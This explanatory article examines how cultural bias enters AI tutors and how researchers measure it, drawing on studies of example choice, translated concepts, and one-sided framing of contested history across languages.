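# Cultural bias in AI tutors: how it arises, how it is measured and what calibration can do

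## What an AI tutor is, and what it means for one to favour a culture

An AI tutor is a language model set up to teach, together with its instructions, any course material and any information it holds about the student. Students use such tutors for homework, revision and practice, in subjects from arithmetic to history. A tutor can get every fact right and still take one culture's way of life for granted. Suppose a fifteen-year-old asks how compound interest works, and the tutor replies:

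> Say you put $1,000 from your summer job into a savings account that pays 5% a year. After one year you have $1,050. After two you have $1,102.50, because the bank also pays interest on the first year's interest. By the time you move out for college, your money will have grown without any effort from you.

The arithmetic is correct, but a few phrases contain assumptions that a student in Ohio would probably not notice. "Your summer job" and "your money" fit a place where teenagers earn wages during a long summer break and keep them. "Move out for college" implies that leaving home is the normal next step. Many Muslims believe that their religion forbids interest, so in suggesting "a savings account that pays 5%", the reply recommends an account that some students' parents would refuse to open.

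One such reply proves little, since every example has to come from somewhere. It becomes a problem when the summer jobs and the college move appear in reply after reply, whoever is asking. That pattern is tilt, a systematic lean of a tutor's output towards one culture's examples, assumptions or judgements. Tilt can exist without any factual error. Much of it works through framing, which is the choice of what to include, what to put first, which words to use and whose view to present as normal. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that models add the word "traditional" far more often when describing non-Western cultures than when describing Western countries. "A traditional Korean wedding" may be an accurate phrase, but it implies that the default kind of wedding belongs to another culture.

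### From predicting text to teaching

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train the model on an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing. At each position in the text, they adjust the model's internal numbers so that the token the writer used becomes more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text, and its continuations follow the habits of the people who wrote the collection. If most passages about teenagers and savings mention summer jobs, the model is likely to mention a summer job when it continues a text on that subject.

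A model that only continues text makes a poor assistant because it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further, in a phase called post-training. The model first learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Then people, or another model standing in for them, compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the preferred answer more probable than the rejected one. This process can introduce a cultural viewpoint without anyone intending it, because raters who find the summer-job reply clear and friendly will prefer it.

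The tutor is usually a layer on top of such a general model. The main part of that layer is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer, school or teacher gives the model before the student types anything. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a ChatGPT feature that uses custom instructions to make the ordinary model ask guiding questions and give hints. The feature sets the difficulty by asking about the student's level and drawing on memory of earlier chats. OpenAI chose instructions over retraining because it could revise them quickly, and accepted that the model would sometimes behave inconsistently. Khanmigo, the tutor from the non-profit Khan Academy, also withholds answers and instead offers hints and questions about the exercise on the student's screen.

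### How widely students use them

In a national survey of 1,017 people aged 13 to 17 in the United States, 70% said they use AI for schoolwork (Common Sense Media, *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking*, 2026). *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, from Stanford's SCALE Initiative, distinguishes general-purpose assistants from tools made for teaching, but the survey figure includes both. A student who puts a homework question to a general-purpose chatbot gets the model's assumptions without any changes made for teaching.

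Governments are also bringing assistants directly into schools. In Jordan, more than a million students have used one named Siraj, by the company's own count (OpenAI, 2026). In Lima, a programme that pairs a maths tutor with a career coach has reached about 4,500 final-year students in 85 public schools since March (World Bank, 2026).

Access to an AI tutor is a poor guide to how much students talk to it, and the best evidence on this comes from Tennessee. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report a two-year randomised trial in 18 middle schools. In each school, they randomly assigned one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial maths sessions, while the other grades kept their usual sessions. Maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the same gain as Khan Academy practice produces without an AI tutor.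 Students' limited use of Khanmigo may explain why the gain was no larger. Message records from the second year show that 96% of students wrote to it at least once, but the median student sent it nothing on two-thirds of practice days, and only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

A tutor's assumptions can only influence students who read its replies, and these students prompted few. They were also studying remedial maths, which leaves less room for a viewpoint than history or literature. Oreopoulos and Low measured only maths achievement, so their trial is evidence of how much students use a tutor, but not of how that use affects their outlook.

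### Five points where a viewpoint can enter

The assumptions in the compound-interest reply could have come from the training text, the preference training, the system prompt, the student's profile, or the language and wording of the question.

The training text is heavily English. English makes up roughly 90% of the training text of Llama 2, a model from Meta, but only about 40% of the documents in Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. Few developers publish such figures, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated them. They had each of several open models write 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and counted the languages, assuming that a model's output has the same mix of languages as its training text. For the two Llama 2 models they checked, their ranking of languages correlated with the published one at 0.77 and 0.80. English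 also made up a far larger share of the other models' output than of Common Crawl.

The English text used to train language models leans towards American usage. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, collected 1,813 pairs of matching American and British forms and counted them in six large training collections. The American share of the matched spellings ranged from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in a collection of books. Spelling matters little in itself, but it is easy to count, and text with American spelling probably also refers to American school years and bank accounts.

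Training on example answers and the preference training that follows both add to the lean. Nayeem and Rafiei found that 76% of the matched forms in 21 public post-training datasets were American, and 81% in the data on preferences, rewards and safety. The same stages also shape a model's opinions. The experiments in *Value Drifts* (2025) indicate that a model's values come mostly from the example answers. Widely used preference data then mostly reinforce those values, because the preferred and rejected answers express similar ones. When the researchers deliberately made the values in the two sets of answers differ more, preference training could override what the model had learned earlier.

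Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured how strongly a lopsided collection of opinions affects a model trained on it. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different answers, and trained three small open models on mixtures containing from 0% to 100% of one group's answers. Their score is the number of questions on which the model's answer matches that group's, divided by the number on which it matches either group's. On questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the mixture. When 70% of the training answers came from one group, the model's score for that group tended to be above 70%. On other questions, the models' answers also shifted in the direction of the mixture, but less. Letting the models reason before answering removed most of the exaggeration,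 but they still favoured the group that supplied more of the answers. The study compared American groups rather than national cultures, but the mechanism does not depend on which groups disagree.

The system prompt can carry an unintended viewpoint. When OpenAI released study mode, the software developer Simon Willison got the model to output its instructions and published an extract in *OpenAI: Introducing study mode* (Willison, 2025). It tells a tutor that cannot learn the student's level to "aim for explanations that would make sense to a 10th grade student," though OpenAI may have changed the wording since. The instruction concerns difficulty and may affect nothing else, but tenth grade is a year in American schools, so a model writing for a tenth grader has some reason to choose examples from American life, such as a summer job. Course material is supplied at the same point, and a tutor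 given a chapter from a national textbook will tend to repeat that chapter's choices.

The student's profile includes any name, country, grade or past conversations the tutor has on record. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, sometimes adding a sentence such as "I am from India." Two other language models scored the advice from 1 (family and community first) to 5 (the individual first). All three models' advice moved towards the family end when the prompt named a country. The size of that shift is uncertain because the study compared every country with the same baseline, which was in English and named no country.

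Language has a less consistent effect. With the stated country held fixed, switching from English to the local language moved Claude's advice 0.14 points towards the family and Gemini's 0.14 points towards the individual; for GPT-5.4 the difference was not statistically significant. A student who switches to Hindi therefore won't reliably get a more Indian answer. Changing the wording of the prompt has a more predictable effect, though it can be small. When Nayeem and Rafiei asked GPT-4o for British English, their classifier labelled 45% of its answers to encyclopedic questions American, down from 79%. For StableLM, a small model from a British company, the share fell only from 74% to 70%.

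When neither the instructions nor the question specifies a viewpoint, the student gets the default answer, which the two kinds of training determine. Psychologists call the populations they study most often WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Models' answers to opinion surveys tend to resemble those of Western populations, so the default answer is a sensible first place to look for cultural bias.

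### Error, quality and offence

Tilt is different from factual error, though the two are easy to confuse. When asked simply for English, all ten models that Nayeem and Rafiei tested, most of them from 2024 and 2025, gave mostly American answers, between 69% and 79% of the time on encyclopedic questions. The American spellings were not mistakes, since "catalog" is as correct as "catalogue". A tutor can also make an error that favours no culture, such as putting the second-year balance at $1,100.

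Lower quality in some languages is a different problem from cultural bias. Takase and Honda gave models the same school maths problems in eleven languages. Google's Gemma-3-27B solved 96% of them in English and 76% in Japanese, while the smaller Llama-3.1-8B solved 79% and 53%. The Japanese student gets a worse tutor, which is unfair, but a wrong answer to a maths problem doesn't express a cultural viewpoint. Such gaps can also narrow while a cultural bias persists. Between two generations of the Chinese model Qwen, at the same size, the score in Swahili rose from 57% to 74%, but getting better at maths in Swahili doesn't necessarily stop a model from writing as if the student has a summer job.

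Many safety tests look for offensive content, such as slurs, stereotypes and demeaning generalisations. The compound-interest reply contains none, so it would pass. Liu and colleagues have direct evidence that a model's tilt can change without a matching change in offensive content. After shifting their models' opinions, they ran three standard tests of social bias and eight of general ability, and neither set of scores consistently followed the shift. A school that has checked a tutor for accuracy and stereotypes has therefore not yet checked it for tilt.

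### What to calibrate towards

Calibration means adjusting a tutor until its measured distance from a stated reference point is acceptable. (Statisticians also use the word for something different, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.) A tutor's tilt has a size and direction only relative to the reference point, which might be a curriculum, a population's survey answers or the weight of evidence.

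Jeripity Venkata's audit scores the models' advice on a five-point scale and subtracts the score of each country's answers to the World Values Survey. On whether a woman should keep her career after marriage, Indian answers score 2.08, so advice that scores 3.9 is 1.82 points more individualist. Across all countries and dilemmas, the models' advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers, but for Japan it was 0.43 points less individualist. The figures are rough because the two scoring models agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.58) and advice on arranged marriage is compared with answers to a question about divorce. Still, they are enough to show that whether advice is "too Western" depends on the country it is compared with, and that the direction of the gap can change from one country to another.

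A survey average describes what people around the student think, but it doesn't show whether a tutor should match them. The standard could instead be the range of views that reasonable people hold, or the weight of evidence. For choosing examples, the learner's surroundings are usually the sensible standard. A student in Karachi loses nothing if an example about savings uses rupees and mentions banks that share profits instead of paying interest.

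The candidates lead to different answers when the same student asks where human beings came from. Suppose most families nearby believe that God created the first humans directly. A tutor calibrated to the learner's surroundings would start from that account and treat it as the normal one. A tutor calibrated to the range of reasonable views would present it alongside evolution and the view of the many believers who accept both. Its designers would first have to decide whose views count as reasonable, and much of the dispute over neutrality begins with that decision. A tutor calibrated to the weight of evidence would answer that humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor, even if few people in the town agree.

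Evidence does not settle every such conflict. If the student asks whether it is wrong to charge interest, research can show how lending affects borrowers and savers, but not whether a religious prohibition is binding. A tutor that relied only on the weight of evidence could not answer the question.

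## Examples, analogies and translated concepts

An example teaches by tying a new idea to something the student already knows. Suppose a tutor introduces negative numbers with a thermometer that reads 3 degrees in the evening and −2 in the morning, after the temperature falls 5 degrees overnight. A student from a place with frosty winters already knows that the scale continues below zero, and only has to see that subtraction can too. A student in Colombo, where the temperature rarely falls below 20 degrees, has to take it on trust that the scale goes below zero, which is what the example should explain. Debt would be a better example for that student, because someone who has 3 rupees and owes a shopkeeper 5 is 2 rupees short.

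Suchdev and Lovato (2026), in *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, draw on older psychological research to explain why unfamiliar settings put students at a disadvantage. To solve a word problem, a student first builds a mental picture of the situation. Working out an unfamiliar setting uses working memory, the limited capacity to hold information in mind, and leaves less of it for the mathematics. Unfamiliar settings may also make students feel that the material was written for someone else, and research links a sense of not belonging to lower motivation and achievement.

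### Do familiar examples improve learning?

The best experimental evidence is mixed. *Cultural Context in Standardized Tests* (Dobrescu, Holden and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial with 1,135 students around Dubbo, a regional centre about 400 kilometres from Sydney. Half the students took tests in the style of Australia's national exams, and the other half took versions that an Aboriginal education organisation had rewritten around local life. An independent check found the two versions equally difficult, apart from one reading passage, which the writers then adjusted.

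Local wording raised reading scores by 0.27 standard deviations, or about 1.4 correct answers out of 33. The gain was similar for Indigenous and non-Indigenous students. The rewritten numeracy tests made no reliable difference to scores in either year group, but non-Indigenous students in the younger group left more questions blank.

After each test, students rated from 0 to 100 how well they recognised people and places from their community. Local wording raised that rating by about 18 points in numeracy, where scores didn't improve, and by less than 6 points in reading, where they did. Recognising their own town in a question therefore doesn't seem to explain why students scored higher in reading. Local wording may help more in reading because a reading test depends mostly on understanding the passage, whereas a student can often solve a numeracy question by picking out the numbers, but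 the trial didn't test this. It also measured performance on a single test, so it can't show whether students learn more from local examples over a term.

Other results are more encouraging but harder to interpret. Suchdev and Lovato cite a 2026 study by Ntumi and colleagues in which unfamiliar settings made word problems take more mental effort, while familiar ones improved clarity and engagement. The programme described in the University of Kansas' *Intervention based on science of reading, math boosts comprehension, word problem-solving* also had positive results. But it combined familiar words with reading instruction and group vocabulary practice, so it is unclear how much the familiar words contributed.

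On this evidence, familiar settings can help students understand a text, but it is unclear whether they help with mathematics. An American example in a maths lesson may hinder a student in Kathmandu very little. It would probably hinder the student more in history or literature, where much of the work is understanding what someone wrote.

### The Nepal study

Acharya, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors*, measured how often models give local examples within one national curriculum. They took science and maths questions from Nepal's approved textbooks for Grades 5 to 10 and put them to two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and two Chinese ones, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2. People familiar with the curriculum marked the answers pass or fail on seven criteria. To pass on contextual relevance, an answer had to use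 examples a Nepalese student could relate to, such as local geography, plants or customs.

| Answers that passed (%) | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3-235B | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the question | 97.7 | 99.7 | 94.8 | 97.8 |
| Factually correct | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.0 | 96.1 |
| Clear for the grade | 90.9 | 90.6 | 90.1 | 77.5 |
| Contextually relevant | 97.8 | 95.0 | 90.3 | 80.1 |
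| Engaging | 99.1 | 97.1 | 95.6 | 89.2 |
| Free of harmful content | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Correct solution | 98.1 | 99.6 | 97.5 | 95.1 |
| Overall | 97.6 | 97.4 | 95.3 | 90.8 |

Kimi K2's irrelevant examples included US dollars, Western holidays and snow in tropical settings. In Grade 5 maths, only 61.3% of its answers passed on relevance. Both Chinese models did worse on relevance than both American ones, so a tutor from a neighbouring country isn't necessarily a better fit. Every model did worst on clarity, so a Nepalese student was more likely to get a confusing explanation than one with foreign examples.

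The relevance scores are a poor measure of Western bias because the marking rule, "Generic/Western examples = Fail", fails generic examples as well as Western ones. An answer that explains fractions with a plain number line fails, and so does one that uses a Thanksgiving pie. Acharya and colleagues conclude that nearly four in ten of Kimi K2's Grade 5 maths explanations used "alienating or confusing cultural references", but some of the failed answers may have contained no cultural reference.

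Some of the questions push the scores in the other direction. One asks for an explanation of photosynthesis using plants from the Terai, Nepal's southern plains, and another states a loan amount in Nepalese rupees. A model can pass these by repeating the setting in the question, so they don't measure which setting it would use by default.

Acharya and colleagues don't report how many questions they used, how many people marked the answers or how often the markers agreed. Their figure for Kimi K2 in Grade 5 maths, 0.6129, matches 19 passes out of 31. If the sample was that small, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 44% and 76%. They also ran the test in English, and developers have since released newer models. The comparison between the models is more reliable than the percentages because all four answered the same questions and were marked by the same rule. The comparison suggests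 that Kimi K2 used Nepalese settings less readily than GPT-4o.

### Western defaults in other languages

Asking a model in another language doesn't reliably produce local examples. Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, showed this for Arabic with 628 prompts made from Twitter posts. They removed one item from each post, such as a dish, a name or a city, and compared the probabilities that language models gave to Arab and Western replacements. They drew the replacements from a list of about 20,000 items and tested 16 models across the whole study.

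In 250 of the prompts, only an Arab item made sense. In one, for example, the writer praised their own Arab cooking and then named the dish they had made that day, with the name left blank. Pairing each of 50 Arab dishes with each of 50 Western ones gives 2,500 ways to compare what could fill the blank. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the Western dish the higher probability. A model that made full use of the context would score close to 0, while one that ignored the context and had no bias toward either culture would score about 50.

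Most models scored between 40 and 60, about the same as on prompts where an item from any culture would fit. Naous and colleagues describe this as a preference for Western items, but a score near 50 is better evidence that the models made almost no use of the Arab setting. When the models completed sentences freely, some suggested alcohol even after a mention of Islamic prayer.

Even models trained only on Arabic had high bias scores, partly because much Arabic text isn't about Arab life. When Naous and colleagues compared six collections of Arabic text, Wikipedia was the most Western-centred, largely because many of its articles cover Western subjects. Local news and tweets were the least Western-centred. Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, supplied Arabic names for about 9,500 places in North America but only about 1,000 in the Arab world. Most models trained on several languages scored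 higher still. Their training text is mostly English, and Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* that such text contains far more about Christmas than about Diwali.

The amount of text is only part of the explanation. Naous and Xu (2025) tested models on matching Arabic and English sentences in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*. In nearly all cases, the models adapted to Arab settings better in English, except for food and drink, where they did poorly in both languages.

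Language models can have more trouble recognising Arab names in Arabic than in English, partly because many of these names are also ordinary words. *Makloube* is a rice dish, but the word also means "flipped", so a model has to work out which meaning applies. When Llama 3.3 70B had to pick out the place name in an Arabic passage, it identified 81% of Arab places and 96% of Western ones. In English, it identified more than 98% of both. Accuracy in Arabic also dropped for Arab items that appear more than a million times in web text, many of which have several meanings. More Arabic training text may therefore not be enough to fix this. A student who asks in Arabic could get more Western examples than one who asks in English.

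*Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test in nine Asian languages with four newer open models and found a weaker version of the pattern. In most cases, the models gave the Western item a higher probability in 30 to 40% of comparisons where only the local item made sense. They usually favoured the local item, but much less consistently than the context required. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 did best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

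Other results in *Camellia* don't fit a simple Western bias. The models were often better at picking out Asian items than Western ones from a passage, and Llama and Gemma tended to associate Western items with negative feelings.

Filling gaps in social media posts is very different from tutoring, but similar defaults appear when models write freely. In *Fabula* (2026), a study of writers using a storytelling tool built on language models, one writer reported "Caucasian western culture names". Another found that characters were white and middle class when hints about their background were deliberately left out of the prompt.

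Even when a model chooses a local item, it may present it as foreign. *CULTURE-GEN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) had three models complete sentences about a neighbour's dinner, clothes or favourite music, with neighbours from 110 countries and regions. For many Asian, African and Eastern European countries, the models used the label "traditional" and often added an explanation in brackets, as in "harira (a rich lentil soup)" for an Algerian neighbour. They did this much less for English-speaking countries. When the prompt named no country, the answers overlapped most with items the models associated with Western Europe, the Nordic countries and the English-speaking world.

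An Algerian student doesn't need a tutor to explain what harira is. But the prompts partly justify the explanation, because a person who describes a neighbour as Algerian probably isn't Algerian. A fairer test for a tutor would state that the student is Algerian and check whether the model still adds the explanation in brackets.

### How a concept loses its meaning in translation

A tutor can also translate every word acceptably and still teach the wrong idea. Dictionaries often translate the Indonesian word *malu* as "shame" or "embarrassment", but *AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias* (Barkin, 2026) describes it as closer to a shared awareness of where one stands among other people. A person might feel *malu* after speaking out of turn in front of elders, or when a relative's behaviour reflects badly on the household.

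Barkin, an anthropologist who studies Indonesia, questioned ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English and Indonesian. The models mentioned the social side of malu when he asked them to define it, but all three treated it as a private emotion when he used the word while describing a situation. One typical answer recommended self-reflection and building confidence.

Suppose a student is reading a novel in which a daughter feels malu because her brother has insulted a guest. A tutor that attributes the daughter's reaction to low self-confidence would give the student a fluent but wrong explanation, because she is reacting to the harm the insult does to her family's standing.

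Similarly, the models' answers about *pendidikan*, the Indonesian word for education, centred on individual development, critical thinking and preparation for work. They largely left out ethical discipline, which Indonesian schooling has historically emphasised. Barkin cites research which found that models do much of their reasoning in English and translate the result at the end. That would explain how the English idea of shame could replace the Indonesian one partway through an answer.

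Barkin's article describes typical answers without counting them, so it can't show how common the problem is. It does suggest a way to look for the problem. A school that asks a tutor to define malu will probably get a good answer, so it also needs to check how the tutor uses the word in stories or advice.

### When a local example is only a token

Correcting a Western default can lead to the opposite failure, in which local details become stereotypes. Acharya and colleagues give "Imagine you are buying momos in Kathmandu" as a suitable example. A single problem about buying momos (dumplings) is fine, but because the rule applies to each answer separately, a tutor that set every problem at a momo stall would get full marks for relevance.

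Suchdev and Lovato found this kind of repetition when they told Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to act as a primary school teacher in India, Pakistan or Italy and adapt 60 maths problems for their students, in seven languages. In all 21 combinations of model and language, the adapted problems had less variety than the English originals. Personal names lost the most. Their entropy, a measure of variety, fell by 2.64 bits, which is like cutting the number of equally common names to about a sixth.

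The adaptations were also shallow. The models nearly always changed the currency and people's names, but they kept terms such as "third-graders", although Indian students are in "Standard 3" and Pakistani students in "Class 3". In some Urdu and Sindhi versions, an Easter egg hunt became an egg-finding competition at Eid, which is not an Eid custom. For Bengali-speaking students in India, 77 of 101 currency references used the taka, the currency of Bangladesh. The prompt had named India, so a lack of information about the student can't explain the mistake.

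Some stereotypes are more harmful than those about food. In the Arabic study, Naous and colleagues also had models write stories about characters with Arab and Western names. The stories about Arab characters used the word "poor" more often, and many began by saying the character was born into a poor and modest family. A tutor that adds local detail to a word problem could easily portray Arab characters as poor too.

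One way to recognise a token example is to replace the local item with a neutral one. If a problem about sharing 12 momos among 4 friends works just as well with 12 apples, the momos are decoration. They may still make the problem more welcoming, but the Dubbo trial gives little reason to expect that this alone will improve maths scores.

A local example helps more when it contains the relationship the student has to learn. In Kathmandu and the hills, Nepalese families measure land in *ropani*, each of which is 16 *aana*. A student who has heard relatives discuss a plot of 4 aana already has a practical grasp of a quarter, and the tutor can use it to explain why 4/16 and 1/4 are the same amount.

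A familiar example is no use without that relationship. *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?* (Aniefuna, 2026) reports on seven American maths teachers who used ChatGPT to fit problems to their students' interests. For a lesson on circles, ChatGPT suggested Minecraft, which the students knew well but whose world is made of square blocks. The teachers also found that a general reference to video games didn't impress students, who wanted a particular game or character.

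A country is often too broad a category for the same reason. The land problem that helps a student in Kathmandu could puzzle one in the Terai, where people measure land in *bigha* and *kattha*.

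## How accounts of contested subjects take a side

A tutor can move a word problem from Ohio to Kathmandu without changing the mathematics. In history, the people and places are fixed, but the tutor's framing can still favour one country.

### Two accurate summaries of one event

In June 1940, the Soviet Union took control of Bessarabia, a region that now lies mostly in Moldova and had been part of Romania since 1918. A tutor could summarise the event in a way that leans towards Romania:

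> In June 1940, the Soviet Union occupied Bessarabia, whose assembly had voted in 1918 to join Romania. Stalin had already secured Hitler's secret agreement not to object. The Soviet government sent Romania an ultimatum, and the Romanian army withdrew. A year later, the Soviet police deported thousands of families. Soviet leaders claimed that they were only taking back land that Romania had seized.

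It could also lean towards the Soviet Union:

> Bessarabia belonged to the Russian Empire from 1812 until the empire collapsed. Romanian troops entered the province in 1918, and it became part of Romania. The Soviet Union never accepted this, and in June 1940 it regained the territory after Romania agreed to withdraw. Poor peasants received land. A year later, thousands of families were deported. Romanians regard these events as an occupation.

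Much of the difference comes from which facts each summary includes. Both cover 1918, but the Romanian-leaning one mentions the assembly's vote and leaves out the Romanian troops, while the Soviet-leaning one does the opposite. One summary mentions Hitler and the other mentions land for peasants, but neither mentions both.

The order in which an account presents events changes who seems to have started the dispute. The Soviet Union appears to act first in the account that opens in 1940, and Romania in the one that opens in 1812.

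The labels "occupied" and "regained" both describe the movement of Soviet troops into Bessarabia. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) examines how Wikipedia's language editions describe this event, using a language model instructed to look for pairs such as "occupation" and "liberation" or "ultimatum" and "agreement". The paper itself calls the event the "Soviet occupation of Bessarabia". That may well be the right term, but a student needs to know about the ultimatum that preceded it to judge.

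The two summaries also differ in whether they name the people responsible, as in "The Soviet police deported thousands of families", or leave them out, as in "thousands of families were deported". Each summary states its own side's view as fact but attributes the other side's view, ending with what that side "claimed" or how it "regards" the matter.

A tutor can correct a one-sided selection of facts by adding a few words, such as that the assembly voted to join Romania while Romanian troops were in the province. Labels are harder to correct because the event needs some name. One solution is to describe what each government did and then say who calls it an occupation and who calls it a liberation. This is worth the effort because AI-written history summaries shifted readers' opinions in an experiment.

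### Omission and mild wording

Models often make an account one-sided by leaving out or softening the worst facts. Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, collected 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. For each event they wrote one account based on mainstream scholarship and one based on a distortion promoted by a government or political movement. They then had five mid-sized models write about every event in 11 formats, such as a textbook passage, a museum label and a speech. Three language models acting as judges decided by majority vote whether each answer was closer to the scholarly account.

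The share of answers that failed that test ranged from 10.6% for Grok-3-mini to 31.6% for Mistral-7B. Depending on the model, only 0.8% to 4.2% of the failed answers endorsed the distortion outright. GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek and Mistral most often failed by mentioning the event but omitting or softening its worst facts (calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict" would be an example). Grok more often presented the two accounts as equally valid.

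Failure rates also varied by format. They were highest for social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches, and among the lowest for textbook passages and fact checks. A student who asks for help with a speech may therefore get a more one-sided account than one who asks for an explanation. When the researchers explicitly asked for the distorted version, 81% to 97% of answers failed.

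These percentages overstate how often models take a side, because they also count ordinary errors. One prompt asked for a museum label about a Soviet industrial accident in 1957 but didn't name it. The model invented a burst dam instead of describing the Kyshtym nuclear disaster. That is a mistake, but it doesn't follow the Soviet version of events. No historians helped choose the events or write the accounts, and the five people who checked a sample of 30 answers agreed with each other only moderately.

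*An Investigation into Value Misalignment in LLM-Generated Texts for Cultural Heritage* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer examples of the individual ways an account can take a side. Asked why an American museum holds some of the Benin Bronzes, a model emphasised that the museum had purchased them and played down that British forces had looted them. Both events happened, so the slant came from which facts the model chose to stress. Another answer, about the removal of a Confederate general's statue, gave only the case for removing it. A third presented the link between the Erlitou archaeological site in China and the Xia dynasty as certain, although archaeologists disagree about it.

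Bu and colleagues found some fault in more than 65% of answers, but that figure includes wrong dates and vague replies. They also tested only small models and limited answers to 70 words, so some omissions were unavoidable.

### How the language of a question changes the answer

The language a student writes in can also influence which facts a tutor selects. *Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 21 inventions and discoveries, nearly all of them with documented claimants from different countries. Russians, for example, often credit the radio to Alexander Popov, while Italians credit Guglielmo Marconi.

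In June 2026, the researchers asked 11 models from China, the United States and Europe their questions in 12 languages. Some questions were open ("Who invented the radio?"), and others named two candidates. They sent each question five times, with no system prompt. A judge model recorded which claimants each answer named and whether the answer acknowledged a dispute. A second judge model agreed with 98.4% of the decisions about names.

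Of the 75,896 coded answers, 4.6% presented one claimant as settled fact and named no rival. Another 34.9% named a main claimant but also mentioned a rival or a dispute, and 60.5% treated the question as unsettled. The 4.6% figure is low partly because only 21 of the 115 questions in each language were open-ended, as a student's probably would be. Answers to open-ended questions presented a single claimant as settled 11.2% of the time, compared with 3.1% when the question itself named two candidates.

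The language of the question had a large effect on some claimants and almost none on others:

| Claimant | Invention or discovery | Claimant's language | Named in that language (%) | Named in other languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popov | Radio | Russian | 85 | 48 |
| Bi Sheng | Movable type | Chinese | 98 | 79 |
| Santos-Dumont | Airplane | Portuguese | 81 | 66 |
| Meucci | Telephone | Italian | 89 | 83 |
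| Paulescu | Insulin | Romanian | 68 | 69 |
| Marconi | Radio | Italian | 100 | 98 |
| Wright brothers | Airplane | English | 99 | 98 |
| Bell | Telephone | English | 100 | 100 |

The share of answers that mentioned Popov rose by 37 percentage points in Russian. The most dominant figures, such as Bell and Marconi, appeared in 98% to 100% of answers whatever the language. An English-speaking student is therefore likely to hear about the Wright brothers but may not hear about Santos-Dumont, while a Brazilian student will probably hear about both.

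Across all claimants, asking in a claimant's language multiplied the odds of an answer naming that person by 1.80. The odds are the chance that an answer names the claimant divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this increase would turn a 50% chance into 64%. The estimate adjusts for answer length, the form of the question, the claimant's prominence and how much the claimant's country commemorates them. On average, the chance of being named rose by only 6.3 percentage points, partly because many claimants were already named in nearly every answer. For open questions alone, the odds were multiplied by 3.01.

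This is probably because each language's texts carry their own national account. Russian texts about the invention of the radio often mention Popov. The Soviet government promoted him as its inventor, and Russia still celebrates an annual Radio Day. A model is therefore more likely to name him when it writes about radio in Russian than when it does so in English.

A language's web text can also come to favour one government's account. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which covers 118 million state media articles, found that such articles make up as much as 17.8% of web text in Uyghur. In reports on the war in Ukraine, Russian media emphasise who controls territory on the ground, while Ukrainian media emphasise internationally recognised control. Censorship can narrow the range of views further. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) points out that most Russian-language web text comes from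 Russia, where the law punishes dissent from the state's position on subjects such as LGBT rights. A model trained on that text learns the state's view, even if many Russian speakers privately disagree with it.

Guey and colleagues couldn't inspect the models' training text, so they tested the explanation indirectly by comparing the length of each claimant's Wikipedia article across languages. Accounting for length barely reduced the effect of language. The effect may come from how writers describe the claimant, or from books and news that Wikipedia doesn't represent. Official commemoration doesn't fully explain it either, because Choe Yun-ui, a Korean claimant to movable type, gained 11 points in Korean even though the researchers found no official honours for him.

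The study also cannot separate the effect of the question's language from that of the answer's, because the models replied in the language of the question 99.2% of the time. A model might be more likely to name Popov because the question is in Russian or because its answer is. Asking in Russian for an answer in English would help to separate the two effects. It also measured only whether an answer named a claimant, and a model can name Popov in order to reject his claim.

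### Romanian history in four languages

*A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran, 2025) tested models on subjects more sensitive than inventions, such as the status of Transylvania, which Romania and Hungary have long disputed. It put 14 statements to 13 models in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English. The models had to answer yes or no, then rate their agreement from 1 to 10, then write a short essay, which a judge model rated.

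In all four languages, the models almost always accepted that the wartime Antonescu regime was responsible for its crimes in the Holocaust. They disagreed more about statements tied to national identity. Agreement with the overall consensus was only 0.38 in Hungarian (equivalent to five of the 13 models) on whether Romanians were the majority in Transylvania in 1918. It was 0.15 in Russian (equivalent to two models) on a statement praising the early record of Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's communist leader.

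Some of the variation is random. The researchers asked each yes-or-no question four times, and the models gave the same answer every time in only 75% of cases in English and Hungarian, 78% in Romanian and 81% in Russian. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the models give a different national account in another language.

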